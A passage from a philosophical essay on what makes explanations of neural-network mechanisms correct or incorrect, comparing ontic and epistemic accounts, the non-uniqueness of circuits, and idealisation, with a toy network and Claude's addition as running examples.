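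Craver argues that moving from logic to psychology does not help either. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a person understands something when the brain's network of neurons activates the right prototype, a stored pattern that represents the general type. Craver replies with the example of Ike, a bookie and gang member who idolises Johnny Ramone and plays the guitar. Someone who knows Ike well stores all of these facts in a single pattern. But belonging to the gang helps to explain why Ike is a bookie, and admiring Ramone helps to explain why he plays the guitar. The pattern does not show which facts explain which, so one has to ask what led to what in Ike's life.

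Craver also has a practical reason for caring about the actual mechanism, which is that a model describing it is more likely to predict what happens when someone breaks or rearranges the parts. Suppose x is 1 and a researcher forces A to 0. The output falls to 0.1 or −0.1. Explanation 1, y = 2A, predicts 0, which is about right. Explanation 2, y = 2C, still predicts 2 because C is still 1.

Craver and David Kaplan turned these standards into two requirements. In the 2011 version that Oleksowicz quotes, the variables in a model must correspond to parts, activities or other features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. Explanation 2 fails the second requirement because, although its variable C corresponds to a real unit, nothing in the network corresponds to the dependency of y on C. An explanation that invented a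 unit D would fail the first requirement.

A later paper by Craver and Kaplan defines completeness relative to a contrast. The complete mechanism for a phenomenon P, as against some alternative P′, consists of all and only the factors relevant to getting P rather than P′. By this definition, B belongs to the mechanism for an output of 2.1 as against 1.9, but not to the mechanism for an output near 2 as against one near 0. Oleksowicz thinks this definition pushes Craver towards a non-ontic view, because somebody has to choose the contrast. That seems too strong, since the network still determines which factors are relevant once the contrast is chosen.

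### Whether the two views disagree about wrong explanations

Craver and Bechtel agree about the black-hole lecture, and they would agree about explanation 2. Illari (2013), in *Mechanistic Explanation*, argues that this agreement is general, and that philosophers would do better to ask what makes an explanation good than what sort of thing an explanation is. In her account, a good mechanistic explanation has to describe the parts and activities that produce the phenomenon and how they are organised (the ontic constraint), in a form that scientists can understand, use and share (the epistemic constraint).

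She finds both constraints in both authors' work. Craver says explicitly that facts about mechanisms can't settle how to draw a diagram or organise a lecture. Bechtel doesn't accept a list of operations a system might perform as a mechanistic explanation until researchers have matched the operations to working parts. By that test, "carries the 1" is not yet a mechanistic explanation, because it names an operation without identifying the part that performs it.

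An explanation can meet one constraint and miss the other. Illari mentions Plato's picture of the soul as a chariot whose two horses pull in different directions, which helps people think about inner conflict but doesn't describe a real mechanism. Claude's story about carrying the 1 has the same problem. A scientist who points at something in the laboratory and says "that's what is doing it" may be correct, but the explanation is not much use. The same would be true of a researcher who circled a region of the network without saying what it did.

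Craver thinks that ontic constraints not only exist but come first, because people judge a lecture or a model by whether it matches the causes, not the other way round. Illari replies that someone can pick out the right causes without explaining anything, so by the same kind of argument one could equally say that intelligibility comes first. Each argument depends on treating one aim of explanation as the main one, so anyone who disagrees about the aim will reject the argument.

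Others, including Dingmar van Eck in 2015, have argued that the epistemic constraints have priority. As Wright and van Eck later summarised his argument, scientists have to discover a mechanism before they can describe it accurately, and discovery is an epistemic process. This is not convincing because, although discovery comes first, scientists still have to get the mechanism right.

Benjamin Sheredos (2016) has a better argument. Oleksowicz quotes him as saying that generality is an epistemic norm, because a general explanation makes clear which cases it covers and so helps people test it and connect it with others. For example, Claude might add 36 and 59 by two paths, it might add all pairs of two-digit numbers this way, and language models in general might do the same. The networks determine which of these claims are true. If all three are, the choice of which to put in a textbook still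 depends on what people want to know, so at least one standard for good explanations does not come from the mechanism.

What people find intelligible also changes. Illari points out that gravity acting at a distance once seemed impossible, and that physicists now call the equations of quantum mechanics elegant. An account of a network that seems bizarre today may therefore come to meet the epistemic constraint without being changed, though familiarity can't make a false account true.

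Illari's two constraints concern what makes an explanation good. Which constraint comes first hardly matters for deciding whether an explanation is incorrect, because both sides already judge that by the mechanism. An account that names the wrong mechanism is incorrect however well it meets the epistemic constraint, while a correct account may be badly written or too long for anyone to follow.

Wright and van Eck see this settlement as a defeat for the ontic view, because a constraint on good explanations applies only to things that can be good or bad, and Craver insists that mechanisms are neither. So anyone who talks about ontic constraints on explanations is already treating explanations as representations. They find the same tension in Craver's 2007 book, where he says that explanations are ontic and that ontic explanations are neither good nor bad, but also aims to clarify the norms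 for good and bad explanations. Craver can avoid the contradiction by saying that the norms are for explanatory texts, but then he needs a reason to deny that the texts are the explanations.

They reconstruct the main argument for the ontic view to see whether it supplies such a reason. Somewhat shortened, it goes like this:

1. The word "explanation" has several senses.
2. One philosophically legitimate sense is the ontic one.
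3. In every other sense, the word means an explanatory text.
4. Explanatory texts are not actual explanations, only representations of them.
5. So actual explanations are ontic.

Wright and van Eck accept the first premise but say that the second does not follow from it, since a word can have several senses without having the ontic one. They regard the third and fourth as stipulations that would appeal only to someone who already believed the conclusion. They call the argument invalid. The inference from the word's ambiguity to the legitimacy of the ontic sense is invalid, but in the form given here the conclusion follows if one grants all four premises. However, nobody has given an independent reason to grant the last three.

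Defenders of the second premise point to sentences like "the moon explains the tides". Wright and van Eck treat these as figures of speech, as Wright had done before, and borrow a further argument from the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben. If the hurricane explains the loss of life, and the hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday, then it should follow that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life. This sounds false, but it would be plainly true with "caused" in place of "explains". So "explains", unlike "caused", seems to depend on how one describes the event, as one would expect if explanations were made of descriptions. A defender of the ontic view can reply that the conclusion about the reported event is true but unhelpful. Even so, this is the best argument from language that Wright and van Eck offer.

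None of this affects Craver's argument from the standards for good explanations, which doesn't depend on the word "explanation". Wright and van Eck answer that argument separately. They say that the ontic constraint is just the truism that explanations should be accurate about whatever they are about, and that every epistemic view already includes it. They are partly right, since Bechtel's view does require accuracy about the mechanism. But the rule that y is within 0.1 of twice C is accurate about what it describes and still does not explain y, because it isn't about what produces y. The requirement that explanations be about what produces the phenomenon is not a truism, and Hempel's theory had no way to express it. Craver is right that a theory of explanation needs some commitment about which facts in the world explain, but he could have made the point without calling those facts "explanations".

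### The word and the rest of the dispute

In *Mechanistic Mayhem*, Hochstein argues that philosophers have partly contributed to disputes like this one by conflating questions about mechanisms, representations of mechanisms and explanations. The question of what the word "explanation" names seems to be an example. If we replace "ontic explanation" with "operative mechanism" and "explanatory text" with "explanation" in anything Craver says about the black-hole lecture, we get something Bechtel would accept. The same rewording doesn't change the verdicts on explanations 1 and 2.

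Wright and van Eck deny that the debate is merely terminological, because defenders of the ontic view mean to say something surprising about what explanations are. No doubt they do, but if settling the debate would change only the words we use, it is hard to see what a researcher with a candidate circuit would gain from it. Illari thinks nobody could force defenders of the ontic view to give up their usage anyway.

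Whether there are undiscovered explanations is also partly a verbal matter. Craver thinks it natural to say that some known phenomena have explanations nobody has found, and that others have explanations too complex for anyone ever to understand. People talk this way about large networks. Bechtel can take the first claim to mean that there are causes nobody has found. Craver's footnotes include another possible reply, which he credits to the philosopher Ken Aizawa. If Hempel's theory is about what it would be rational to expect, rather than what anyone does expect, an explanation can exist as an argument that nobody has yet stated, much as a theorem can have a proof that nobody has written down.

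Explanations that are too complex to understand are harder to translate from one view to the other. Craver cites research by the psychologist Mary Hegarty, which found that mechanisms with more than a handful of parts can overwhelm a single person's ability to follow them. He concludes that explanation can't depend on what one person can understand. Illari replies that Bechtel means the work of many scientists using computers and diagrams, who can understand much more together. The two views still disagree about a network that does something by a process no group of people could ever understand. Craver would say that the behaviour has an explanation which is out of reach, while someone who ties explanation to human understanding would say that it has a cause but no explanation. Both would expect the same things of the network and of the people studying it.

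According to Illari, Bechtel also objects that a cause that no longer exists can't now be explaining anything. Her example is messenger RNA, which a cell uses to build a protein and usually breaks down straight afterwards, while the protein remains. The activations in a network are just as short-lived. But this is a problem only if explaining is something a cause must be doing now. A defender of the ontic view can say that the RNA explains the protein because it helped to produce it.

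General explanations are a more serious problem for Craver. He and Salmon mostly use single events as examples, such as one click or one car accident. Wright and van Eck point out that scientists usually want general explanations, and that Salmon conceded in 1975 that explanations of particular events seldom have much scientific interest. An explanation of heart disease, for example, is not located in any one patient. Yet only the instances of a general type, such as heart disease or the action potential, have effects, so an explanation general enough for most of science can't be a concrete cause. Wright and van Eck allow that defenders might appeal to general causes, such as smoking, but think that general causation is only a generalisation over particular cases.

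This dilemma is less severe for a trained network, because its weights stay the same from one run to the next. In the toy network, the connection from A to the output is a single concrete thing, and the network uses it to compute every value of y. A defender of the ontic view can point to that connection as the explanation of the general pattern.

The full dilemma returns for claims about many networks at once. If several language models add by two paths, no single structure can be the explanation, because each model has its own, and someone has to decide which similarities between them matter. Here it is easier to agree with Bechtel that the general explanation is a general description. Craver could still hold that what happens inside each network makes the description correct, and Bechtel would agree.

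## Whether a network contains one correct explanation to be recovered

Craver and Bechtel both judge a description of a network by what happens inside the network. Some interpretability researchers go further and think a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which they have to extract. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this position against an older view of networks as oracles that give predictions without reasons. A buyer may know that an AI system's past share tips were good, but would prefer to know what makes the recommended company's shares worth buying. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the network's internal calculations contain reasons of this kind.

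They call the explanation inside a network its ur-explanation, after the German prefix for something original. It is the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour over some range of inputs, in terms of the structures the network learned in training. They expect such structures to exist because a network that does well on unfamiliar data must have learned regularities, not just stored answers. In the same way, someone who knows the equation for a pendulum can work out its whole path from the starting conditions. They accept that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on faulty rules of thumb, so not every ur-explanation will be interesting.

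The learned structures include representations, for which they borrow three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. An activation represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information, and patching in the activation from another input can make the model wrongly treat an input as having the property. In the toy network, where y = 2A + 0.1B + 0C, unit A meets all three criteria, but unit C meets only the first, so it doesn't represent x in this sense.

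Real models can also carry information that they don't use. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which researchers removed the information that a classifier had used to identify parts of speech from the activations. This had little effect on BERT's ability to predict words.

### Faithfulness in symbols

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory faithfulness by comparing activations. Let hᵢ(x) be the network's activations at layer i on input x, and let sᵢ(x) be the values that an explanation E gives for that layer. E is explanatorily faithful over a set of inputs D to the extent that

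sᵢ(x) ≈ hᵢ(x) for every layer i and every x in D.

Behavioural faithfulness requires this only of the output. Claude's story about carrying the 1 meets this weaker standard but apparently not the stronger one.

A printout of every calculation the network performs on an input would be perfectly faithful by this definition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives its output for that input. They don't think it is usually a good explanation, since it is neither concise nor illuminating, so researchers must want more than faithfulness from an explanation.

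They also set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must be model-level, concerning the network itself and not the surrounding software, such as a chatbot's search tools. It must be ontic, which they explain as consisting of real entities. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the steps from cause to effect without gaps, so a correlation between shark attacks and ice cream sales would not qualify. And it must be falsifiable, making predictions that a test could contradict.

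### Real parts and real causes

There are two problems with how these definitions treat incorrect explanations. Both objections come from trying the definitions on the toy network, not from published criticism.

Craver used "ontic explanation" for the causes themselves, which can't be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply "ontic" to the accounts people give. They imagine someone who explains a pen's fall by saying that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. They say that anyone who doesn't believe in the aether can't consider this an ontic explanation. By the same reasoning, the claim that a unit D carries x to the output is not ontic, because there is no unit D. The claim would then be an invalid explanation that falls outside mechanistic interpretability, rather than an incorrect explanation within it.

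Requiring explanations to be ontic is in tension with requiring them to be falsifiable. The two conditions don't contradict each other, since Hempel and Oppenheim also required explanations to be both true and testable. But suppose a researcher proposes a feature, tests for it and finds that it was an artifact of the transcoder, like the memorised answer in Olah's example. We would normally say that the researcher had falsified an explanation, but if "ontic" means that the explanation succeeds in referring to something real, there was never a valid explanation to falsify.

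In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that tests can refute a theory but never prove it. If so, nobody could be certain that any explanation was valid on the success reading. Elsewhere they require only that an explanation's entities be real "to the best of our knowledge", but this makes validity depend on current opinion. Hempel and Oppenheim rejected an evidence-based condition for much the same reason.

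The tension disappears if "ontic" means purporting to refer, so that an explanation is ontic when its parts are meant as real parts of the network, whether or not they exist. The claim about unit D is then a valid but false explanation. So is the story about the aether, which means rejecting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's own classification of it. The condition would still exclude accounts whose terms are only useful devices and aren't meant to correspond to anything in the network.

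The other difficulty is that an explanation can match a network's activations and still be wrong about their causes. In Explanation 2, unit C carries x to the output. Written out for every unit, the explanation is A = x, C = x, B = +1 or −1 at random, and y = 2C + 0.1B. Given the value of B, these equations reproduce every activation exactly on every ordinary run, including the output. The explanation is therefore perfectly faithful by the definition in symbols, even though it has the wiring wrong.

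Ayonrinde and Jaburi would reject Explanation 2, because they later add that an explanation's causal structure must match the network's at each stage. Their condition that explanations be causal-mechanistic has the same effect. Their formal definition leaves this requirement out. One repair is to require the activations to match under interventions too. Explanation 2 then fails, because it predicts that forcing A to 0 makes no difference to y. Causal abstraction is a developed version of this repair. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) also adopts the definition and looks for something more general. It proposes compositionality, a principle usually credited to Gottlob Frege, and argues that a faithful explanation has to break the model into meaningful components.

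### The argument for uniqueness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi claim that a network's ur-explanation is unique. Their argument, given in an appendix, adapts a well-known defence of scientific realism, the view that successful scientific theories are approximately true and that the entities they posit exist. For example, satellite navigation depends on predictions from the theory of relativity. The success of those predictions would be close to miraculous if relativity were badly wrong, so it is more reasonable to believe the theory is roughly right.

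Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this "no miracles" argument twice. First, neural networks predict new data extraordinarily well, which would be miraculous if their representations and computations did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. Second, if a researcher's explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at each layer, and those activations also behave as representations under intervention, it would be a great coincidence for the explanation to be far from the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique, and that successful explanations are probably close to them.

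No premise supports the conclusion that there is only one correct explanation. Claude's success at addition is a reason to think it has learned something about arithmetic, but the school method and the two-path method would be equally successful. The second use of the argument assumes that there is one correct explanation and gives a reason to think the researcher's explanation is close to it. This reason is only as strong as the assumption that wrong explanations rarely pass the same tests.

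The claim is true in a trivial sense, because a network has one set of weights and so performs one particular series of calculations on a given run. But that series is the "straightforward explanation", and an ur-explanation is supposed to be more compact. The same series could have several compact descriptions.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the field's usual criteria select a single explanation. It borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions uniquely determine its parameters. The paper counts two explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a way of simplifying but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

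They trained small networks on simple logical operations so that a computer could search the candidate explanations. They searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they deleted some neurons and connections, ran what was left as a separate network, and kept every circuit that gave the right answer on all the inputs. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

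The algorithm-first search started with formulas for the operation and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. It tested each assignment of steps to neurons by activation patching, and accepted an assignment only if the output changed as the formula implied in every case.

The first example was a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained on XOR (1 when the two inputs differ). It contained 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. The algorithm-first search covered only two formulas and found 159 perfect placements, including some for each.

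They then varied the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placed algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placed algorithm. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the components.

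Large language models differ from these networks in ways that might reduce the numbers. Training a network on several operations at once did reduce them, but only up to about four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least that many.

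These results weaken the no-miracles argument considerably. If thousands of incompatible explanations of a tiny network can pass the tests perfectly, it is unsurprising when a wrong one passes. The circuit-first search used weaker tests than the ones Ayonrinde and Jaburi have in mind, but the algorithm-first search used interventions and also found many explanations.

### How different the alternatives are

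Some of the alternatives are more compatible than one would expect from the totals. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit in another XOR network. A certain neuron computes "the inputs are not both 1" in some of them and "neither input is 1" in others, depending on whether the cut-off between low and high activation is set at −0.003 or 0.321. The neuron's activation when exactly one input is 1 must fall between its values for the other inputs, so each interpretation is partly right. They conflict because the method allows each neuron only two values.

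Four formulas passed the algorithm-first search in the same network. Two of them are "at least one input is 1, and not both" and "it is not the case that either both inputs are 1 or neither is", which are logically equivalent. The search placed their steps in the same neurons, and a neuron that stands for "not both" in one formula stands for "both" in the other, so the two formulas surely describe the same mechanism.

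Another of the four formulas differs more substantially. It computes the answer and then combines it with "at least one input is 1", which does not change the result. Whether the network performs this extra step is a real question about its mechanism, and the criteria do not settle it.

A network can also contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. Suppose we change the toy network so that its output is 1 whenever A or C is 1. A circuit with only A is then perfect, and so is a circuit with only C, though they share no internal unit. Both circuits are real, but each is an incomplete explanation, and it would be false to claim that its unit is the only route to the output. The full explanation is that A and C are each sufficient.

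*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes overdetermination from underspecification, in which the data are insufficient to decide between different explanations. It recommends more targeted interventions for overdetermination and a narrower class of permitted explanations for underspecification. In the changed network, the useful intervention is to remove A and C together, since removing either alone has no effect.

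### Levels, stricter criteria and precision

One reply is that different accounts can be true at different levels. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a biological neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and the product of a lower-level one, in which ion channels open and close. They reject the idea that a network has one true division into parts.

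This point about levels is right, but it doesn't explain away the results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the goal and the way of simplifying fixed. Williams and colleagues also conclude that researchers should judge a division into parts by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the network's "real" structure. That contrast seems overdrawn, because a division that reliably supports intervention has to get at least some of the causes right.

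Another reply is to make the criteria for an explanation stricter. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity criteria, such as preferring the smallest circuit, did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They see more promise in criteria that account for all of the network's states and require a causal reason for leaving out any component.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a longer list of virtues for choosing between explanations. They were prompted by a real dispute, in which two groups of researchers proposed what appeared to be valid but mutually inconsistent mechanisms for the same model. One of the virtues is being hard to vary. An explanation E has it if no small edit to E would raise the score

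log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability of the observed data according to E, and k(E) is a measure of E's complexity. A good explanation on this view is one that people can't easily adjust to fit whatever they observe.

The score may not identify a single explanation, because an explanation only has to score higher than similar ones, and many may do so. In the network whose output is 1 whenever A or C is 1, the account that names only A and the account that names only C are equally accurate and equally simple. The account that names both scores lower than either, because it is more complex and fits ordinary runs no better. It scores highest only if the data include the right interventions. Simplicity is still useful for ruling out an account with steps that do nothing, such as the formula that repeats part of its calculation.

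Another reply is that explanations are relative to a degree of precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that one must choose a metric, since there are different ways to measure how far an explanation is from the network.

Whether the equation y = 2A is good enough for the original toy network depends on how much error someone can tolerate and on the metric. The equation does very well if the metric is variance, but it is no help in determining whether y is positive or negative when x is 0.

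This helps with part of the problem, because two accounts at different precisions needn't compete. It also limits what Ayonrinde and Jaburi can mean by a unique ur-explanation. They think the best explanation depends on how much precision people want and how they measure it, so they could claim at most one ur-explanation for each combination of the two. Even that would need an argument, because the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted all passed the same tests perfectly.

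### Evidence from language models

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to real language models, using a simple copying task. When a sequence such as A B C D is followed later by A B C, the model has to produce D. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

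Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits they extracted for common and rare tokens looked different, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency also helped with tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core that most of the circuits shared recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance. The researchers conclude that the extraction method produces one of many interchangeable diagrams of the same computation.

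They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that in six of them the two rules relied on different components. In these six, the method found circuits that differed in function as well as in structure. This makes their main result more convincing, although they did not test for differences at particular token positions or among features inside a component.

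The result doesn't hold everywhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a functional test in which the circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a language model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two different circuit diagrams describe the same mechanism.

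There is also a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The idea is that a network has so many subsets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same output. Twenty connections, for example, have just over a million subsets. If each subset's total contribution lies between 0 and 100, and we divide that range into 100,000 equal steps, many subsets must fall in the same step as another, so their totals differ by at most 0.001. Differences this small don't change the model's preferred answer when it is ahead by a clear margin.

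The theorem is about circuits that agree in their outputs, so it gives a strong reason not to rely on behavioural faithfulness. It doesn't show that all these circuits are equally good accounts of what the whole network does.

The choice of parts raises the same problem. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each set of activations down into a few active elements. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that activations can be decomposed in other ways. Two researchers who start with different lists of parts could therefore draw different circuits.

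### Why some explanations are still wrong

Even if a network has several correct explanations, others can still be incorrect. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on the XOR network, and four passed. All 56 compute XOR correctly, so comparing outputs could not have excluded any of them, but the interventions excluded 52.

Several accounts can pass the same test without any of them being correct. If two of them contradict each other, they can't both be right, and the test is too weak to distinguish them. A better test might show that one or both are wrong. If they don't contradict each other, both can be true, like the formulas that differ only in whether a neuron stands for "both" or "not both".

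Even if a trained network has many acceptable explanations, some explanations are still wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper describes a similar experiment with an untrained version of BERT that had random weights. A simple classifier could still use the network's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones with some success, but it would be wrong to conclude that this untrained BERT had a mechanism for judging reviews.

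Explanation 2 also fails the more permissive standards. If we treat it as a circuit in the original toy network, keeping unit C with its actual weight of 0 and deleting A and B, the output is always 0, so it fails even the circuit-first test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a pragmatic standard, which treats explanations as useful models for prediction, manipulation and control. But anyone using explanation 2 to control y would adjust C, which has no effect on y. The explanation also fails if we allow for limited precision, because when A is forced to 0, the explanation's prediction can be wrong by about as much as y ever varies.

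## How a false description can still be adequate

Explanation 2 is incorrect because it attributes to unit C an effect that unit A produces. But explanation 1 is false too, since y = 2A omits the 0.1 that B adds or subtracts. If falsehood alone made an explanation incorrect, both would be incorrect, and so would almost every published circuit.

### Whether every explanation must be wrong

Some critics accept something close to that conclusion. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to training a complicated model and then explaining it with a simpler one that copies most of its behaviour. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a simple model that was completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. A useful explanation must therefore differ from the original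 somewhere.

A full list of a network's weights and connections is enough to run the network on any input. A complete and wholly accurate description of a network is therefore a copy of it, and is no easier to understand than the network itself.

But a description can be accurate without being complete. "y is larger when x is 1 than when x is 0" is true of the toy network on all ordinary runs, but leaves out nearly everything else. Rudin's simple models can't avoid error by leaving things out, because they have to produce an output for every input, and any output that differs from the original's is an error. A circuit diagram can omit parts of the network without being false, but only until a researcher runs the circuit on its own to test how well it matches the network. The omitted parts then need some value, such as zero or an average, and the value the researcher picks will usually differ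 from the real one.

An explanation can match a model's outputs perfectly and still differ from the model, since two models can reach the same outputs by different steps. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's predictions, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and that COMPAS seems not to be linear. A model that uses race could therefore imitate one that doesn't, just as 2C imitates 2A. She prefers to call such imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

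Rudin also argues that an explanation which agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time is wrong the other 10 per cent, and so cannot be trusted. This argument is less persuasive when we know where the errors fall. Explanation 1 gives the wrong number every time, but it is always off by 0.1, so we can safely use it to tell whether an output is near 2 or near 0.

### The reply from idealisation

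Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends approximate explanations against Rudin and others who suspect that they are only rationalisations. His main example is LIME, a method that makes small changes to a single input, records how the original model's output changes, and fits a simple linear equation to the results. He states the objection as an argument:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the original model.
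2. The explanation is imperfectly accurate about the original model.
3. An explanation of which both these things are true probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. So such explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises but rejects the third, because the first two are also true of scientific models that people learn a great deal from. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The model behind it treats the molecules as if they never interact, although real molecules do.

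It is possible to see exactly why this does so little harm. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that physicists can derive a more accurate law with as many correction terms as they like. It has the form

PV = nRT(1 + b·n/V + …),

where b depends on how the molecules interact and n/V is how tightly they are packed. Suppose b·n/V is 0.001 for some thin gas. The ideal law is then off by about a tenth of one per cent. If someone packs the same gas a hundred times more tightly, the term grows to 0.1 and the error to about 10 per cent, ignoring the later terms. The assumption that molecules don't interact was false all along, but it matters only in the second case.

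Fleisher suggests three signs that a misrepresentation is useful in this way: it makes the model simpler, it marks something as unimportant (often by giving it an obviously false value such as zero), and it helps people focus on one causal pattern among many. He argues that LIME has all three. When LIME greys out everything in a photograph except a cat's face, it falsely implies that the rest of the picture has no influence on the original model, but viewers can see from the greying that the rest matters little.

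These signs can mislead. Explanation 2 is a very simple equation, sets the influence of A and B to zero, and directs attention to a single unit. Fleisher calls the signs defeasible and says that a model must also make good predictions, but explanation 2 does that too on ordinary runs. However, it doesn't describe a real causal pattern, which on his account means that changing one thing while holding others fixed would change another. So to tell whether a zero is a helpful flag or a mistake, somebody has to find out whether that part makes a difference.

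His reply refutes the general claim that an inaccurate explanation can't provide understanding. But he doesn't claim to have shown that LIME's explanations usually succeed, and he notes that LIME and similar methods often identify different features as important to the same decision.

### What different accounts would excuse in a circuit

Abstraction means leaving out details without saying anything false, whereas idealisation means saying something one knows to be false because it concerns something that makes no relevant difference. Sullivan illustrates the contrast with the map of the London Underground, which leaves out detail but also shows winding tunnels as straight. The straight lines are harmless for a passenger changing trains, but they would mislead an engineer digging a new tunnel.

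Explanation 1 can be an abstraction or an idealisation. A researcher who says that A contributes 2 to the output when x is 1, and doesn't mention B, has abstracted. One who writes "y = 2A", knowing that B has a small effect, has idealised. A researcher who writes it believing that B has no effect has made a mistake, though possibly a harmless one. Many philosophers call any deliberate distortion an idealisation, even a harmful one. In the narrower sense used here, a harmful distortion is an error, even if it is deliberate.

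The philosopher Michael Strevens has the strictest of the well-known accounts. He holds that the causal factors an idealised model distorts are "details that do not matter to the explanatory target" (quoted in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*). Sullivan describes the test as removing or distorting factors for as long as what remains still entails the event. For example, suppose the event is that y is greater than 1 on a run where x is 1. A is 1, its weight is 2 and B can shift the output by at most 0.1, which together entail that y is at least 1.9. The explanation can therefore leave out B's actual value but must keep A's.

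On Strevens's account, a false statement about a component of a circuit would be acceptable only if the behaviour would occur whether or not the statement were true. Lindsey and colleagues omit from their addition diagrams the features indicating that a prompt is about arithmetic. If someone went further and claimed that these features have no effect, the claim would be harmless in explaining why Claude answered 95 rather than 94, but it would be an error in explaining why Claude answered with a number at all.

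Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) finds little agreement among philosophers about what justifies deliberate distortion, and separates several practices. Minimalist idealisation keeps only the most important causes, and Strevens's account is a version of it. Galilean idealisation distorts a system purely to make it easier to work with. It would justify treating a feature as either on or off because the full analysis would take too long. But it gives no reason to think that the feature's exact strength is unimportant, so a researcher can't cite the resulting circuit as evidence that the strength doesn't matter.

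In multiple-models idealisation, scientists use several models that make incompatible assumptions because no single model does everything they want. Chemists, for example, use two incompatible models of how atoms bond. The same reasoning would justify keeping two circuit diagrams for the same behaviour, one better at predicting outputs and the other easier to follow, but not believing both where they contradict each other. Sullivan thinks the practice might suit LIME and its rivals, but points out that it would need an account of how to weigh the models when they conflict.

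### One falsehood and two questions

Whether a false statement about the toy network matters depends on what someone wants to explain. Suppose x is 1, B is +1 and y is 2.1. One person might ask why y is near 2 rather than near 0, and another might ask why it is 2.1 rather than 1.9. The table shows how three false statements affect the answer to each question.

| False statement | Why is y near 2 and not near 0? | Why is y 2.1 and not 1.9? |
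|---|---|---|
| "B has no effect on y" | Harmless | Error |
| "A is always 1" | Error | Harmless |
| "C contributes the 2, and A does nothing" | Error | Harmless |

B can change y by only 0.2 in total, which matters for the second question but not the first. A matters only for the first. Changing it from 0 to 1 moves y from near 0 to near 2, but A is 1 whether y is 2.1 or 1.9, so someone asking only about those two outputs can treat it as fixed.

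The last row is more surprising, because a person who believes that y = 2C + 0.1B has the wiring wrong but still answers the second question correctly by saying that B was +1 and not −1. That answer doesn't depend on which unit contributes the 2.

A first attempt at a criterion would be that a false statement is an idealisation if it doesn't concern a difference-maker, a factor whose change would change the phenomenon. This is too generous. "C carries x to the output" is about C, and C is not a difference-maker for anything, so the rule would excuse explanation 2. The trouble is that the statement presents C as a difference-maker when it isn't one. A better criterion is this:

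*A false statement is an idealisation only relative to a stated phenomenon, contrast and tolerance, and only if it concerns neither a factor that makes a difference to that contrast nor one that it wrongly presents as making a difference to it.*

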